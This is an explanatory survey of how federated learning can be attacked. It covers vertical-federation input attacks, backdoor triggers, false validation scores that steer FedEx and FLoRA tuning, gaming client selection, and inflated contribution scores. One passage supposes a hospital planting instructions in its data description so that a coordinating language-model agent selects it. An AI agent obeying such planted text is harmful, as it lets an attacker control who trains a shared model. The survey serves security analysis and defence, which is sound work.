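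To find these inputs, the attacker adjusts its own input to bring the prediction closer to the answer it wants and to reduce the influence of the other members' data. It cannot see the other members' models, so it estimates the gradients from changes in the joint prediction. This requires a few examples of the other members' inputs, and 20 were enough for MNIST. Pang and colleagues suggest that accomplices could become customers of the bank and tell the attacker what data they submitted. The researchers also report success when the attacker knows only the range of the bank's data.

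The next table shows the share of the attacker's inputs that forced the same answer for at least 95% of the other member's test data. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, each member held half of every picture. The restricted attack kept its changes within the normal variation of each feature.

| Dataset | Unaltered inputs | Restricted attack | Unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit records | 25.0% | 54.1% | 99.0% |
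| Vehicle data | 0.9% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| MNIST | 0.9% | 33.9% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 91.3% | 97.7% |
| Photographs with text tags | 0.0% | 40.0% | 45.2% |

A quarter of the credit records dominated without any attack, because the model had only two possible answers and often gave the same one. The restricted attack therefore added less there than its 54.1% figure suggests. On MNIST, only 4.9% of restricted inputs succeeded when Pang and colleagues raised the threshold from 95% to 99%. But the restricted inputs were hard to recognise. A classifier trained to tell them from normal inputs scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

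The attacker may also profit, because some vertical federations pay members according to how much their data influenced each prediction, and a dominating input makes the other members' data appear worthless. These federations usually consist of two to four companies that know each other, so members could audit each other's records. An audit might work better than a statistical filter, because the submitted data look normal but do not match what the company knows about the customer.

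### Between poisoning and evasion

Some attacks combine the two methods. Queyrut and colleagues mention malicious clients that find adversarial examples on the shared model and then train it to keep misclassifying them. This is poisoning, because it changes the model for everyone, and the attacker uses the gradient method only to choose its training data. An honest client that trains on the same pictures with correct labels is doing adversarial training, which is a defence. The malicious updates may be small at first because the model already gives the wrong answer. They would have more effect once honest clients began to correct it.

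An attacker can also wait until training is over and then search for a pattern that makes the model fail on any picture carrying it. Such a pattern looks like a backdoor trigger, but the attack is evasion if nobody tampered with the training. For comparison with their own attack, Pang and colleagues computed a single perturbation for unpoisoned vertical models trained on MNIST and fooled them on about 90% of pictures. The result shows how well a pattern can work without a backdoor, although they counted any wrong answer as a success, while a backdoor usually has to produce one particular answer.

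Attacks such as A3FL combine poisoning with an optimised trigger. Testing the same trigger on a clean model would exaggerate the effect of poisoning, because the attacker fitted that trigger to the poisoned model. A fairer comparison would optimise a new trigger for the clean model with the same effort. If the best trigger succeeds on 95% of inputs with the poisoned model and on 60% with the clean one, poisoning added 35 percentage points. Even if the server rejected every malicious update, the attacker could still succeed on 60% of inputs.

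## What automated federated learning chooses and how

In the attacks described so far, an engineer had already chosen the network and the training settings. In automated federated learning, an algorithm makes some of these choices, usually based on information the clients send.

Automated federated learning most often chooses the configuration, meaning settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of local epochs. To compare configurations, the algorithm needs the validation loss, which is the model's error on examples not used in training. Only the clients can measure this on their own data. Architecture search also depends on the clients' data, typically through gradients they compute. To choose the clients for a round, a server may use their reported losses and dataset sizes, and how fast they respond. An algorithm that chooses the aggregation rule, or writes the whole training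 program, works from a person's description of the task, the clients' descriptions of their data, and trial runs.

### Why tuning is harder than in one data centre

An engineer in a data centre can train 100 models with different configurations and test them all on the same validation data, but in a federation every trial uses communication rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives one to ten days as the typical time to train a model on phones, so 100 full trials in a row would take between 100 days and almost three years. McMahan and colleagues could train more than 2,000 models because they simulated the clients.

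The validation data are also spread across clients, and the server receives results from only a few at a time. Suppose one configuration gives an average accuracy of 82% and another gives 80%, and accuracy varies between clients with a standard deviation of 15 points. If ten different clients test each configuration, the worse one will look better about 38% of the time. With 100 clients for each, this still happens about 17% of the time.

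*Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (Khodak, Tu and colleagues, 2021) identifies two more difficulties. Privacy protections may limit how often the server can use a client's data, and clients that adapt the shared model to their own data must repeat that training before they can test a configuration.

Successive halving saves rounds by stopping poor configurations early. In the version that Khodak and colleagues used, the server starts with 27 configurations, trains each for a limited number of rounds, and keeps the best nine, then three, then one. Each elimination uses only the latest round's validation losses, so an unlucky selection of clients can remove a good configuration. Averaging the losses over earlier rounds did not clearly help, perhaps because older losses come from a less trained model.

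### FedEx tunes while it trains

Khodak and colleagues proposed FedEx to make better use of the losses. It trains one shared model and adjusts the probabilities of several configurations along the way. At first, all $k$ configurations are equally likely. Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the selected clients the shared model and the probabilities $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$.
2. Each client draws a configuration at random with these probabilities and trains with it.
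3. The client tests the trained model on its own validation data and returns the model, the configuration it drew and the validation loss.
4. The server combines the models as usual and shifts probability towards configurations with low losses.

For the last step, the server computes a score for each configuration $j$:

$$g_j = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,(L_i - \lambda)\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = j]}{\theta_j \sum_i v_i}$$

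Here $v_i$ is the number of validation examples client $i$ has, $L_i$ its loss, $c_i$ the configuration it used and $\lambda$ a baseline loss. The term $\mathbf{1}[c_i = j]$ is 1 if the client used configuration $j$ and 0 otherwise. The server multiplies each $\theta_j$ by $\exp(-\eta g_j)$, where $\eta$ controls the size of the adjustment, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose two configurations, A and B, each have probability 0.5, and four clients have equal amounts of validation data. The two that drew A report losses of 0.9 and 1.1, and the two that drew B report 1.3 and 1.5. With a baseline of 1.2, the scores are −0.2 for A and +0.2 for B. If $\eta = 1$, the probabilities of A and B become about 0.60 and 0.40.

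Dividing by $\theta_j$ corrects for how rarely clients draw an unlikely configuration, but it also gives each report on that configuration more influence. A report counts ten times as much when the probability $\theta_j$ is 0.05 as when it is 0.5.

FedEx can tune only the settings that clients use in local training. The server's settings, such as its learning rate, need an outer search that runs FedEx several times. FedEx's configurations must also be similar, because training became unstable when they differed too much. Khodak and colleagues therefore drew one configuration at random and took the others from within a tenth of each setting's range on either side of it.

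The FedEx experiments compared successive halving alone with successive halving with FedEx running inside it, using the same number of communication rounds. The five tests of the shared model used Shakespeare's plays, handwritten characters and CIFAR-10. FedEx lowered the error rate in four tests, by 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points, and raised it by 0.6 points in the other. With three trials per test, every gain was smaller than the variation between runs of successive halving, so the improvement is plausible but not firmly established.

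### FLoRA tunes before training

FedEx works only if clients with different configurations can still combine their models. This is difficult for gradient-boosted decision trees, which companies often use for tabular data. These models add up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *FLoRA* (Zhou, Ram and colleagues, 2021) also works for such models and needs only one federated training run.

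Each party first tries many configurations (500 in one test) on its own data, without contacting the others. It then sends the configurations and their losses to the server. The server uses them to fit a loss surface, a function that predicts the loss of any configuration, including untried ones. It then trains the federated model with the configuration that has the lowest predicted loss.

The method assumes that a configuration that works well for each party alone will also work well for all of them together. This is not always true, because a party with few examples may need a simpler model than the combined data would support.

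How the server combines the lists also matters, because each party searches mainly among settings that suit its own data. Suppose hospital A finds a loss of 0.10 at a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss of 0.20 at 0.3. Hospital B has tried only rates near 0.3, where its loss is 0.22. If the server fits one function to all the results, it will predict a loss of about 0.10 at the lower rate and choose that rate, although only A has tried it.

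The server can instead fit a separate function for each hospital. If B's function predicts a loss of 0.40 at the lower rate, the average loss over the two hospitals is 0.25 at that rate and 0.21 at the higher rate, so the server chooses the higher rate, 0.3. It makes the same choice if it compares the larger of the two hospitals' losses at each rate. Zhou and colleagues also tried a single function with a penalty wherever its predictions were uncertain.

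Each version scores 0 if it performs as well as the best configuration found by tuning on the pooled data, and 1 if it performs as well as the default of a standard software library. With three parties and seven datasets, the mean score was 0.42 for the single function with a penalty, 0.44 for the average, 0.49 for the maximum and 0.59 for the single function without a penalty. On one small dataset, the version without a penalty scored 1.33, which is worse than not tuning.

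These scores come from models trained on pooled data, because repeated testing in a real federation would have taken too long. In a real federated system, the largest gain was on a dataset of oil spills, where the single function without a penalty raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) from 59% to 74%. The version with a penalty, which had been best on average, gained almost nothing there. However, the test set probably contained only about 16 spills, so recognising one more would raise balanced accuracy by three points.

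Zhou and colleagues conclude that FLoRA copes with highly heterogeneous parties. But they divided the data at random, so the parties differed mainly because some datasets were small.

### Architecture search with DARTS and FedNAS

Training every possible network separately would take too much computation, even in a data centre. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2019) instead combines the options into one large network and trains them together.

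Suppose that one step in an image network could use any of three operations. A convolution computes a weighted sum of neighbouring values, max pooling takes the largest of them, and a skip connection passes the input on unchanged. DARTS runs all three and mixes their outputs:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} p_o \, o(x), \qquad p_o = \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}$$

Each operation $o$ has an architecture weight $\alpha_o$, which determines its share $p_o$ of the mixture. This is called a continuous relaxation because it replaces a choice between separate options with shares that can change gradually. Training can therefore adjust the architecture weights by following a gradient, as it does the model's other parameters.

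Architecture weights of 1.61 for the convolution, 1.10 for max pooling and 0.69 for the skip connection give shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. If their outputs are 2, 1 and −1, the mixed output is 1.1. The mixed output changes with each architecture weight at the rate $p_o\,(o(x) - \bar{o}(x))$, which is 0.45 for the convolution, −0.03 for max pooling and −0.42 for the skip connection. If a larger output would reduce the error, training raises the convolution's weight, lowers the skip connection's and hardly changes max pooling's.

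DARTS uses training data to adjust the model's ordinary parameters and validation data to adjust the architecture weights. When the search ends, it keeps only the strongest operations and retrains the resulting network.

FedNAS, which He, Annavaram and Avestimehr introduced in 2020, spreads this search over the clients. Each client uses its own training and validation data to compute gradients for both the ordinary parameters and the architecture weights. The server averages the resulting changes to both and sends out the new values, so every client influences the choice of architecture. If two operations have almost equal weights at the end of the search, a small change in the average can decide which one remains.

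Running every operation also takes much more computation and memory than running one, which matters on phones. Khodak and colleagues considered the mixture less practical for federated learning, so FedEx has each client draw a single configuration. They note that FedEx could in principle search for architectures too. A later system, HANF by Seng and colleagues, searches for an architecture and tunes the training settings at the same time. According to *AutoFL* (2023), HANF performed competitively with other architecture searches on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

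### Choosing clients by their utility

Choosing clients at random treats them equally, but the server may spend rounds on clients whose data the model already handles well, or wait for slow phones. Utility-based selection favours clients that are likely to speed up training. In Oort, introduced by Lai, Zhu and colleagues in 2021, the server gives each client the utility

$$U_i = n_i \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i} \ell_k^2} \;\times\; \min\left(1, \frac{T}{t_i}\right)^{a}$$

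where $n_i$ is the client's number of examples, $\ell_k$ the loss on example $k$, $t_i$ the time the client needs and $T$ the target length of a round. The exponent $a$ sets the penalty for being slow. High losses count in a client's favour because such examples tend to produce large gradients, so the model may have more to learn from them.

A client with 100 examples and a loss of 2 on each has a utility of 200 if it finishes on time. If it takes twice the target time and $a = 2$, its utility falls to 50, the same as that of a client that finishes on time with 100 examples and a loss of 0.5 on each. Oort also tries some clients it has not used before, since it has no losses for them yet.

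In power-of-choice, a method by Cho, Wang and Joshi, the server draws a group of candidate clients at random, asks each for the current shared model's loss on its data, and selects those with the highest losses. A high loss does not always mean the data is useful, because a client with wrong labels will also have a high loss, even if the errors are accidental.

Jarczewski, Talasso and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Federated Learning*, propose that a language-model agent switch between client-selection methods during training. It could use Power-of-choice when clients have similar hardware but different data, and Oort when both loss and efficiency matter. They warn that selecting by loss can introduce bias, and that clients with better hardware or connections may gain too much influence over the model. The agent could correct for this by reading descriptions of the clients, such as a note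 that a sensor is in a rural area. Jarczewski and colleagues also expect an agent to distinguish unusual honest clients from malicious ones by their context. Context could help where the updates alone are ambiguous, but a malicious client may be able to write its own description.

### AutoFL and the cost of privacy protection

The AutoFL framework chooses both the type of model and the model's settings. Its search method, Bayesian optimisation, predicts from earlier trials which configuration is worth trying next. The framework can weigh accuracy against memory use and processor time, then present the best compromises to an engineer, who makes the final choice.

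AutoFL accounts for privacy and security countermeasures but does not tune them. The engineer decides in advance whether to use secure aggregation or differential privacy, and the search excludes models that do not support the chosen protection. *AutoFL* explains that an optimiser would tend to switch the protections off, because models without them are more accurate or need fewer resources to train, while the loss of privacy is hard to quantify. The protections must also apply during every trial, since a discarded trial can leak data just as the final training run can.

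In the main experiments, the framework tried 100 configurations, training each with ten clients for 20 rounds. On evenly spread MNIST data, the best model reached about 98.3% accuracy. A hand-designed network reached 99.45%, making about a third as many errors. *AutoFL* attributes the gap to the limited search time.

Secure aggregation raised the average time per trial from 25 to 121 seconds. Running 100 trials in a row would therefore take about 3 hours and 20 minutes instead of about 42 minutes. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.8% to 90.7%, though the two searches may not have tried the same configurations.

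Differential privacy caused no significant slowdown. But its guarantee weakens each time training reuses the data, and the search did not track this across trials. The 100 trials used the clients' data in 2,000 rounds in total, of which only 20 produced the chosen model. A guarantee calculated only for those 20 rounds would therefore overstate how well the clients' data were protected.

Hardware also affected the choice. Replacing one of the ten clients with a slower device raised the average time from 37 to 63 seconds. Choosing three clients at random in each round reduced it to 40 seconds, but average accuracy fell from 92% to 89%.

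AutoFL assumes that participants follow the protocol, even if they try to learn about one another's data. Its experiments measure how much protecting privacy reduces performance and do not include poisoning.

### Agents that build the whole system

Language-model agents can also choose the training method and write the program that runs it. Li, Funk and Saeed (2025), in *Helmsman*, describe a system that turns a written request into a working federated program:

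1. A planning agent searches the web and a collection of research papers and drafts a plan, which another agent reviews.
2. The user approves the plan or asks for changes.
3. Teams of agents write and test separate parts of the code, including the aggregation rule.
4. The program runs for five simulated rounds. An evaluating agent looks first for crashes and then for signs of faulty training, such as accuracy that does not improve or rounds in which no clients take part. A debugging agent has up to ten attempts to fix any errors.

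Li and colleagues tested Helmsman on 16 tasks. It completed 13 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 and all 16 with either the newer Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Claude Code, a general coding tool, completed only seven with Sonnet 4.5, so Helmsman's organised workflow made a large difference. In a further test on seven tasks, every task failed when Li and colleagues removed the checks in the fourth step. Removing the human approval did not reduce the success rate.

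The programs Helmsman completed were not always the most accurate. On the 13 tasks covering heterogeneous data or devices, communication limits and personalisation, its training method was more accurate than a specialised method on seven and less accurate on six. On an imbalanced set of photographs, it reached 50.9% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for the specialised method.

The checks help find programming errors, but none of the 16 tasks included malicious clients. The closest was a task with mislabelled pictures, where Helmsman reached 81.6% accuracy and the specialised method 80.6%. A program using plain averaging could pass all the checks, even though a single malicious client could control the average.

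*FedAgentBench* (Saha, Strong and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 language models on coordinating simulated hospitals, using 201 medical image datasets. The server's agent announces a task, and an agent at each hospital reads a description of the local data and offers any datasets that match. Other agents clean the data, convert the hospitals' labels to a common set, and choose one of 40 federated learning algorithms.

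The strongest models handled most steps well. On tissue images, given only a general goal, GPT-4.1 completed 94% of the steps and DeepSeek-V3 completed 89%. Choosing an algorithm was harder than starting training. With detailed instructions, GPT-4o started training in all five runs but completed the step of choosing an algorithm in only one. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

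Translating labels was the hardest step for most models. On skin images, GPT-4.1 matched only 61% of the labels exactly, even with detailed instructions. Some agents put metastatic melanoma, a cancer that has spread, in the "benign" class. If a hospital trained a model on these labels, the effect would resemble data poisoning, although nobody had attacked the system.

Saha and colleagues scored the training step by whether training started correctly, not by the accuracy of the finished model. They did not simulate safety or compliance checks, but they note that the framework could include audits by people or software between its steps.

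The table lists the information behind each kind of choice and what could change if it were false.

| Choice | Signal | Who supplies it | What a false signal could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration during training (FedEx) | Validation loss, number of validation examples, configuration used | Clients in the round | The probability of each configuration |
| Configuration before training (FLoRA) | List of configurations and losses | Every party | The single configuration used for the final model |
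| Architecture (FedNAS) | Changes to the architecture weights | Clients taking part in the search | Which operations stay in the network |
| Clients for each round (Oort) | Losses, number of examples, response time | Clients, though the server can time responses itself | Who trains the model, and how often |
| Model type and settings (AutoFL) | Accuracy, memory use, processor time | Clients and server | The compromises offered to the engineer |
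| Training program and aggregation rule (Helmsman) | Request, web pages, research papers, simulation results | User, outside writers, test system | The code and the aggregation rule |
| Hospitals and algorithm (FedAgentBench) | Task description, descriptions of local datasets | User and hospitals | Which hospitals take part and how they train |

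## False reports that steer an automated choice

A client can train honestly, send a genuine update and still lie about how well a configuration worked on its data. The argument that such a lie endangers the whole federation has three premises:

1. The tuning algorithm relies on scores that clients report.
2. The server cannot check the scores, because it cannot see the data behind them.
3. All clients train with the chosen configuration, so a wrong choice harms every one of them.

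FedEx tunes hyperparameters during training, and FLoRA tunes them before training. In both, the scores that clients report determine the choice. These scores would have no influence if the server tuned on public data instead.

The server can reject some false reports without seeing the data. It can refuse an accuracy below 0 or above 1, and it can cap losses, which have no natural upper limit. But it cannot tell whether an accuracy of 0.55 comes from a dishonest client or from a hospital with unusual patients. Trusted hardware of the kind Google uses for training could in principle compute the scores too, and clients could then distort them only by supplying false examples.

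The harm from a wrong choice depends on the server's list of configurations, because the attacker can only steer the server towards one of them. If they all perform within two percentage points of each other, the attack lowers performance by at most two points. A list with extreme learning rates may include configurations with which the model learns nothing. An operator would notice that, so the attacker may prefer a configuration that is only a few points worse. The wrong configuration would affect every round of training, whereas honest clients gradually undo a single poisoned update.

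### One liar among ten clients

Suppose ten clients test two configurations, and on honest clients' data A reaches an accuracy of 0.80 and B reaches 0.76. Nine clients report these figures. The tenth reports 0 for A and 1 for B. The means become

$$\text{A: } \frac{9 \cdot 0.80 + 0}{10} = 0.72 \qquad \text{B: } \frac{9 \cdot 0.76 + 1}{10} = 0.784$$

and a server that compares means picks B. The medians are still 0.80 and 0.76, so a server that compares medians picks A.

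The median works so well here because the honest clients agree. Suppose instead that their accuracies for A are spread evenly from 0.60 to 1.00 in steps of 0.05, and that each client's accuracy for B is 0.04 lower. The honest medians are again 0.80 and 0.76. With the liar's report included, there are ten reports, so the median is the average of the two middle ones. The liar's report of 0 for A lowers that median to 0.775, halfway between 0.75 and 0.80, and its report of 1 for B raises that median to 0.785.

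| Honest scores | Server compares | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Means | 0.72 | 0.784 | B |
| All equal | Medians | 0.80 | 0.76 | A |
| Spread over 0.40 | Means | 0.72 | 0.784 | B |
| Spread over 0.40 | Medians | 0.775 | 0.785 | B |

The same thing happens in large federations. If A leads by $g$, the mean favours B once the share of lying clients exceeds $g/(1+g)$. For a lead of 0.04, this is 3.8%, or 39 of 1,000 clients. If honest scores are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, using the median instead raises the share the attacker needs to about 10%. The median would protect A better if A's lead were larger or honest scores varied less.

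The server could also have every client test both configurations and report the difference between their scores, then take the median of those differences. In the example, each honest client reports a difference of 0.04 in favour of A, so a single false report does not change the median. In practice, the differences also vary between honest clients, though usually less than the scores do. However, each client has to test every configuration, while a client in FedEx tests only the one it drew.

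FedEx also uses losses, which a client can exaggerate more than accuracies because a loss has no upper limit. In the earlier example with four clients, honest losses raised the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.60. If one of the clients using A reports a loss of 5 instead of 1.1, the probability falls to 0.18. The client can strengthen the effect by claiming more validation examples than it has.

One version of FLoRA judges each configuration by the highest loss predicted for any party. A single party can veto a configuration by reporting a very high loss for it. If it vetoes all but one, the server has to choose the one that remains. These are calculations from the published formulas, and attacks on working systems might be easier or harder.

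### Unreliable choices without an attacker

Tuning can select a worse configuration even when every client is honest. In *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022) trained 128 configurations on each of four datasets, then simulated random search, in which the server tries 16 configurations and keeps the one with the best score. Testing each configuration on very few clients, rather than on all validation clients, raised the median error of the chosen model by up to 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 points on the other datasets.

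Around 100 clients were enough to bring the results close to those of a full test. Adding more clients reduces errors due to chance but not the effect of a fixed share of liars. If 5% of clients lie, the mean shifts by about as much with 10,000 reports as with 100.

Heterogeneous data made the choices worse, and the worst results came from biased participation. Kuo and colleagues made clients more likely to report on a configuration if it worked well for them, as might happen if owners of good phones take part more often. On CIFAR-10, with few clients per test, the chosen model's error reached 90%, no better than guessing. Some configurations did badly overall but made no errors on a few clients' data, as when a model that labels every picture a cat is tested on a client that has only pictures of cats. An attacker could exploit this without reporting false scores, by running clients with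 very one-sided data and having them report only when the result suits the attacker.

Differential privacy adds another source of error. In these experiments, the server added random noise to each average accuracy, with a typical size of

$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon\,|S|}$$

where $M$ is the number of tests, $|S|$ the number of clients in each test and $\varepsilon$ the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more privacy. With 16 tests, 100 clients and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise is about 0.16, four times A's lead over B. When fewer than 1% of clients took part in each test, $\varepsilon = 1$ made the search about as good as picking a configuration at random.

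The same noise limits what one liar can do. A client can move an average over 100 accuracies by at most 0.01, which is small next to the noise of 0.16. More generally, differential privacy guarantees that changing one client's report multiplies the probability of any choice by at most $e^\varepsilon$, or about 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$. For ten liars working together, that limit becomes $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which is too large to offer any protection. At $\varepsilon = 100$, the guarantee offers no protection against even one liar. Privacy noise therefore protects the choice only from a very small number of liars, and it reduces the influence of honest clients too.

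Methods that stop poor configurations early suffered most from noise. Kuo and colleagues compared four search methods with 1% of clients per test and $\varepsilon = 100$. On every dataset, the method that did best without noise did worst when noise was added, and that method always used early stopping. Each elimination is another chance for an error, which a malicious client could exploit with one false report at the right moment.

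Kuo and colleagues suggest tuning on public data that the server already holds and sending the clients only the winning configuration. This worked about as well as tuning on the clients' data when the two tasks were alike, such as predicting words on Reddit and on a forum for programmers. A poorly matched dataset could give a worse result than a random choice, but was sometimes still better than very noisy reports from the clients. They proposed the method to deal with noise, but it should also stop false scores, since clients don't report scores at all. An attacker would have to tamper with the public dataset instead.

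### Votes in place of scores

Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi (2025), in *DP-HYPE*, have clients vote for configurations. They designed the method for institutions with enough computing power to train models on their own:

1. Each client trains a model on its own data with every candidate configuration.
2. It fills in a ballot with a 1 for each of the $k$ candidates that did best and a 0 for the rest.
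3. It adds a little random noise to every entry.
4. Secure aggregation adds up the ballots without revealing any of them, and the server picks the candidate with the highest noisy total.

A dishonest client that would have reported 0 for A and 1 for B can now only withhold one vote from A and give one to B. Changing a whole ballot lowers $k$ totals by one and raises $k$ others by one, so a single client can move the vector of totals by a distance of at most $\sqrt{2k}$. The noise must be large enough to hide a change of this size, regardless of the number of candidates. With five votes per client and $\varepsilon = 1$, this requires noise with a standard deviation of about 12.5 votes. The paper lists that figure as a variance, but its formula gives it as the standard deviation.

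The method works if good candidates get many more votes than bad ones. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the good candidate with the fewest votes and the bad candidate with the most, let $b$ be the number of bad candidates, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. The probability of choosing a good candidate is at least

$$1 - \frac{b\,\sigma}{\gamma\sqrt{\pi}}\, e^{-\gamma^2/(4\sigma^2)}$$

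With 95 bad candidates, a gap of 60 votes and $\sigma = 12.5$, this is about 96%. If ten malicious clients each move a vote from that good candidate to that bad one, the gap shrinks by two votes per client, to 40, and the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee is lost well before the attack works, because the noise still has only about a 1% chance of lifting this bad candidate above the good one.

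Malicious clients have more influence when honest votes are split. If 20 candidates are equally good and 80 honest clients each vote for five of them, each good candidate gets 20 votes on average. Twenty malicious clients can give one bad candidate 20 votes too, and noise could then easily decide the result. The server could reduce the splitting by grouping similar configurations before the vote, though the attacker might group its own votes to match.

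Liebenow and colleagues assume in their main analysis that clients and server follow the protocol, and they discuss violations in an appendix. They argue that voting gives some natural protection, because one ballot can change the totals only slightly. But they note that secure aggregation hides the ballots, so nobody can see whether a client has followed the rules. A client could enter 1,000 instead of 1 for its favourite candidate, and its influence would then have no limit. They suggest an aggregation protocol called GOPA, which can check inputs without revealing them. The protection from voting therefore depends on such a check, which can enforce only the ballot's format, so a client could still vote for five bad candidates.

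The appendix also considers clients that leave out their share of the noise to weaken privacy. Liebenow and colleagues argue that clients cannot coordinate this because they cannot see one another's votes. Hiding the votes would not stop an attacker who controls several clients and can give them the same instructions beforehand. The other remedy in the appendix, having honest clients add extra noise, does not depend on keeping attackers from coordinating.

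The paper supports its claims about malicious clients with argument, and its main experiments measure accuracy and privacy with honest clients. Those experiments still show how much a wrong result could matter, because many of the 100 candidates, which included learning rates as low as one ten-millionth, produced models no better than guessing.

### Poisoned data can change the best setting

An attacker can also influence tuning without lying about a score, by poisoning the training data so that a different configuration really does work best. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, studied this for regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. The penalty they used adds

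$$\frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

to the training error, where $w$ is the list of parameters and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A few extreme examples can pull an unpenalised model a long way. With a strong penalty they move it much less, but the model may then be too simple to fit the honest data.

Earlier studies had fixed $\lambda$ and looked for the most harmful data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the defender choose it again after the attack, which gives a bilevel problem, one optimisation inside another:

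$$\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) \quad \text{where} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_w L(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, \lambda,\, w)$$

The inner problem is ordinary training on the honest data $D_{\text{tr}}$ and the poisoned data $D_p$. In the outer problem, the attacker picks the poisoned data to raise the error on a validation set $D_{\text{val}}$, and the defender picks $\lambda$ to lower it. Solving this exactly is impractical, so the researchers adjusted the poisoned data and $\lambda$ step by step, using the gradient of the validation error. The defender needs a small validation set that the attacker cannot change, but the attacker knows everything, including this set.

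The experiments used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on three tasks, including telling handwritten zeros from eights. When the defender used a weak penalty, or one tuned on clean data before the attack, errors rose sharply as the share of poisoned data grew. A very strong penalty kept errors stable but made the model noticeably worse when there was no attack. The penalty learned on the trusted set performed as well as the one tuned on clean data when there was no attack, and about as well as the very strong one under heavy poisoning. This learned penalty grew stronger as the attacker added more data.

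A defender who tuned the penalty before the attack and kept it fixed may therefore use too weak a penalty, and a researcher who holds the penalty fixed may wrongly conclude that regularisation does not help. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) extended the work to deep networks and a second type of penalty in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, and reached similar conclusions. They also found that separate penalties for different layers can help, because poisoning affected the later layers more.

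All of this concerns training in one place. Federated clients can poison their data too, so there is no obvious reason for the best penalty to stay the same when a federation is attacked. It also seems reasonable to retune the penalty when testing a federated defence, as an operator would. The trusted validation set is harder to transfer, because the clients in a federation usually supply the validation data, and a malicious client can poison both its training and its validation examples.

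Suppose 20% of the validation examples carry the attacker's false labels. With a strong penalty, the model gives the correct answer on 90% of honest examples and the attacker's answer on 10% of the poisoned ones. With a weak penalty, the figures are 80% and 95%. The measured accuracies are

$$0.8 \cdot 0.90 + 0.2 \cdot 0.10 = 0.74 \qquad 0.8 \cdot 0.80 + 0.2 \cdot 0.95 = 0.83$$

so the tuner picks the weak penalty and the honest clients lose ten points. On a trusted set it would pick the strong one. Tuning could thus make a poisoning attack worse in the federated setting, though this follows from the arithmetic and not from an experiment. A server that can collect trusted data, as FLTrust requires, could use the same data to tune the penalty.

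### Clients that make themselves attractive

Many systems choose the clients for each round based on values the clients report. In their survey *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning*, Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022) warn that malicious clients may change their data or behaviour to get selected. They did not test this, but a calculation shows how large the effect could be.

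Suppose ten of 1,000 clients are malicious and the server needs ten clients per round. If it chooses at random, a round includes 0.1 malicious clients on average. Power-of-choice favours candidates that report high losses. If the server draws 50 candidates, an average of 0.5 are malicious, and the server will select any that report enormous losses, so the attacker's share rises fivefold. If the server asks all 1,000 clients for their losses, the ten malicious ones can fill the whole round. A rule that needs an honest majority cannot help in that case, even though only 1% of the federation is malicious.

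Selection by speed has a similar weakness. In a method called FedCS, clients estimate how long their training will take, and the server drops the slow ones. The server can catch a client that gives a short estimate and then responds late. But a client that makes up its update does not need to train, so it can actually be one of the fastest.

Selection can also be a defence. Németh and colleagues describe a method that tests each client's model on the server's own data and gives inaccurate ones less weight. It maintained performance when ten of the 50 clients were malicious. Like FLTrust, it depends on data the attacker does not control. A backdoored model could still pass an ordinary accuracy test.

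Random selection removes the incentive to appear attractive, as long as nobody can influence the draw. *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Thai and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple protocol in which clients can influence it. Each client registers a public key, and a fixed formula computes each round's participants from the keys and the round number. A dishonest client can wait until everyone else has registered, then try keys until it finds one that the formula selects. If 1% of clients take part in each round, a client needs about 100 attempts to get into one particular round and about 10,000 to get into two particular rounds.

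They address this by drawing new public randomness from the blockchain for the selection. Each client combines this randomness with a secret key to find out whether it has been chosen, and the others can verify the result. Their main concern was a dishonest server that picks participants to expose one client's update, but the method also prevents clients from searching for keys that would get them selected. Random selection slows training. Németh and colleagues cite an experiment on clothing pictures in which power-of-choice needed half as many iterations as random selection to reach 60% accuracy.

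Language-model agents that choose participants from written descriptions may be easier to deceive than a selection formula. In a system like FedAgentBench's, a dishonest hospital could describe data it does not have, or include instructions for the coordinating agent to select it. The benchmark's scores measure how many steps the agents complete, so they provide little evidence of how the agents would handle such text.

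### Inflated contribution scores

Companies that train a model together may want to share the profits according to how much each one contributed. Leave-one-out, a simple way to score a client's contribution, subtracts the model's performance without that client's updates from its performance with everyone's. If accuracy is 90% with all five clients and 88% without the first, that client scores two points. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the gain from adding a client to every possible group of the others. GTG-Shapley approximates this value with fewer tests.

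Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, attacked both scores in federations of five clients. In the first attack, a client that could see the other clients' updates and the server's validation data chose its own update to maximise its score. The table gives the average increase in score on a census dataset used to predict income.

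| Score and data | One attacked round (the third) | All attacked rounds together |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, even data | 0.0008 (214%) | 0.0037 (2,120%) |
| Leave-one-out, heterogeneous data | 0.0016 (210%) | 0.0078 (3,862%) |
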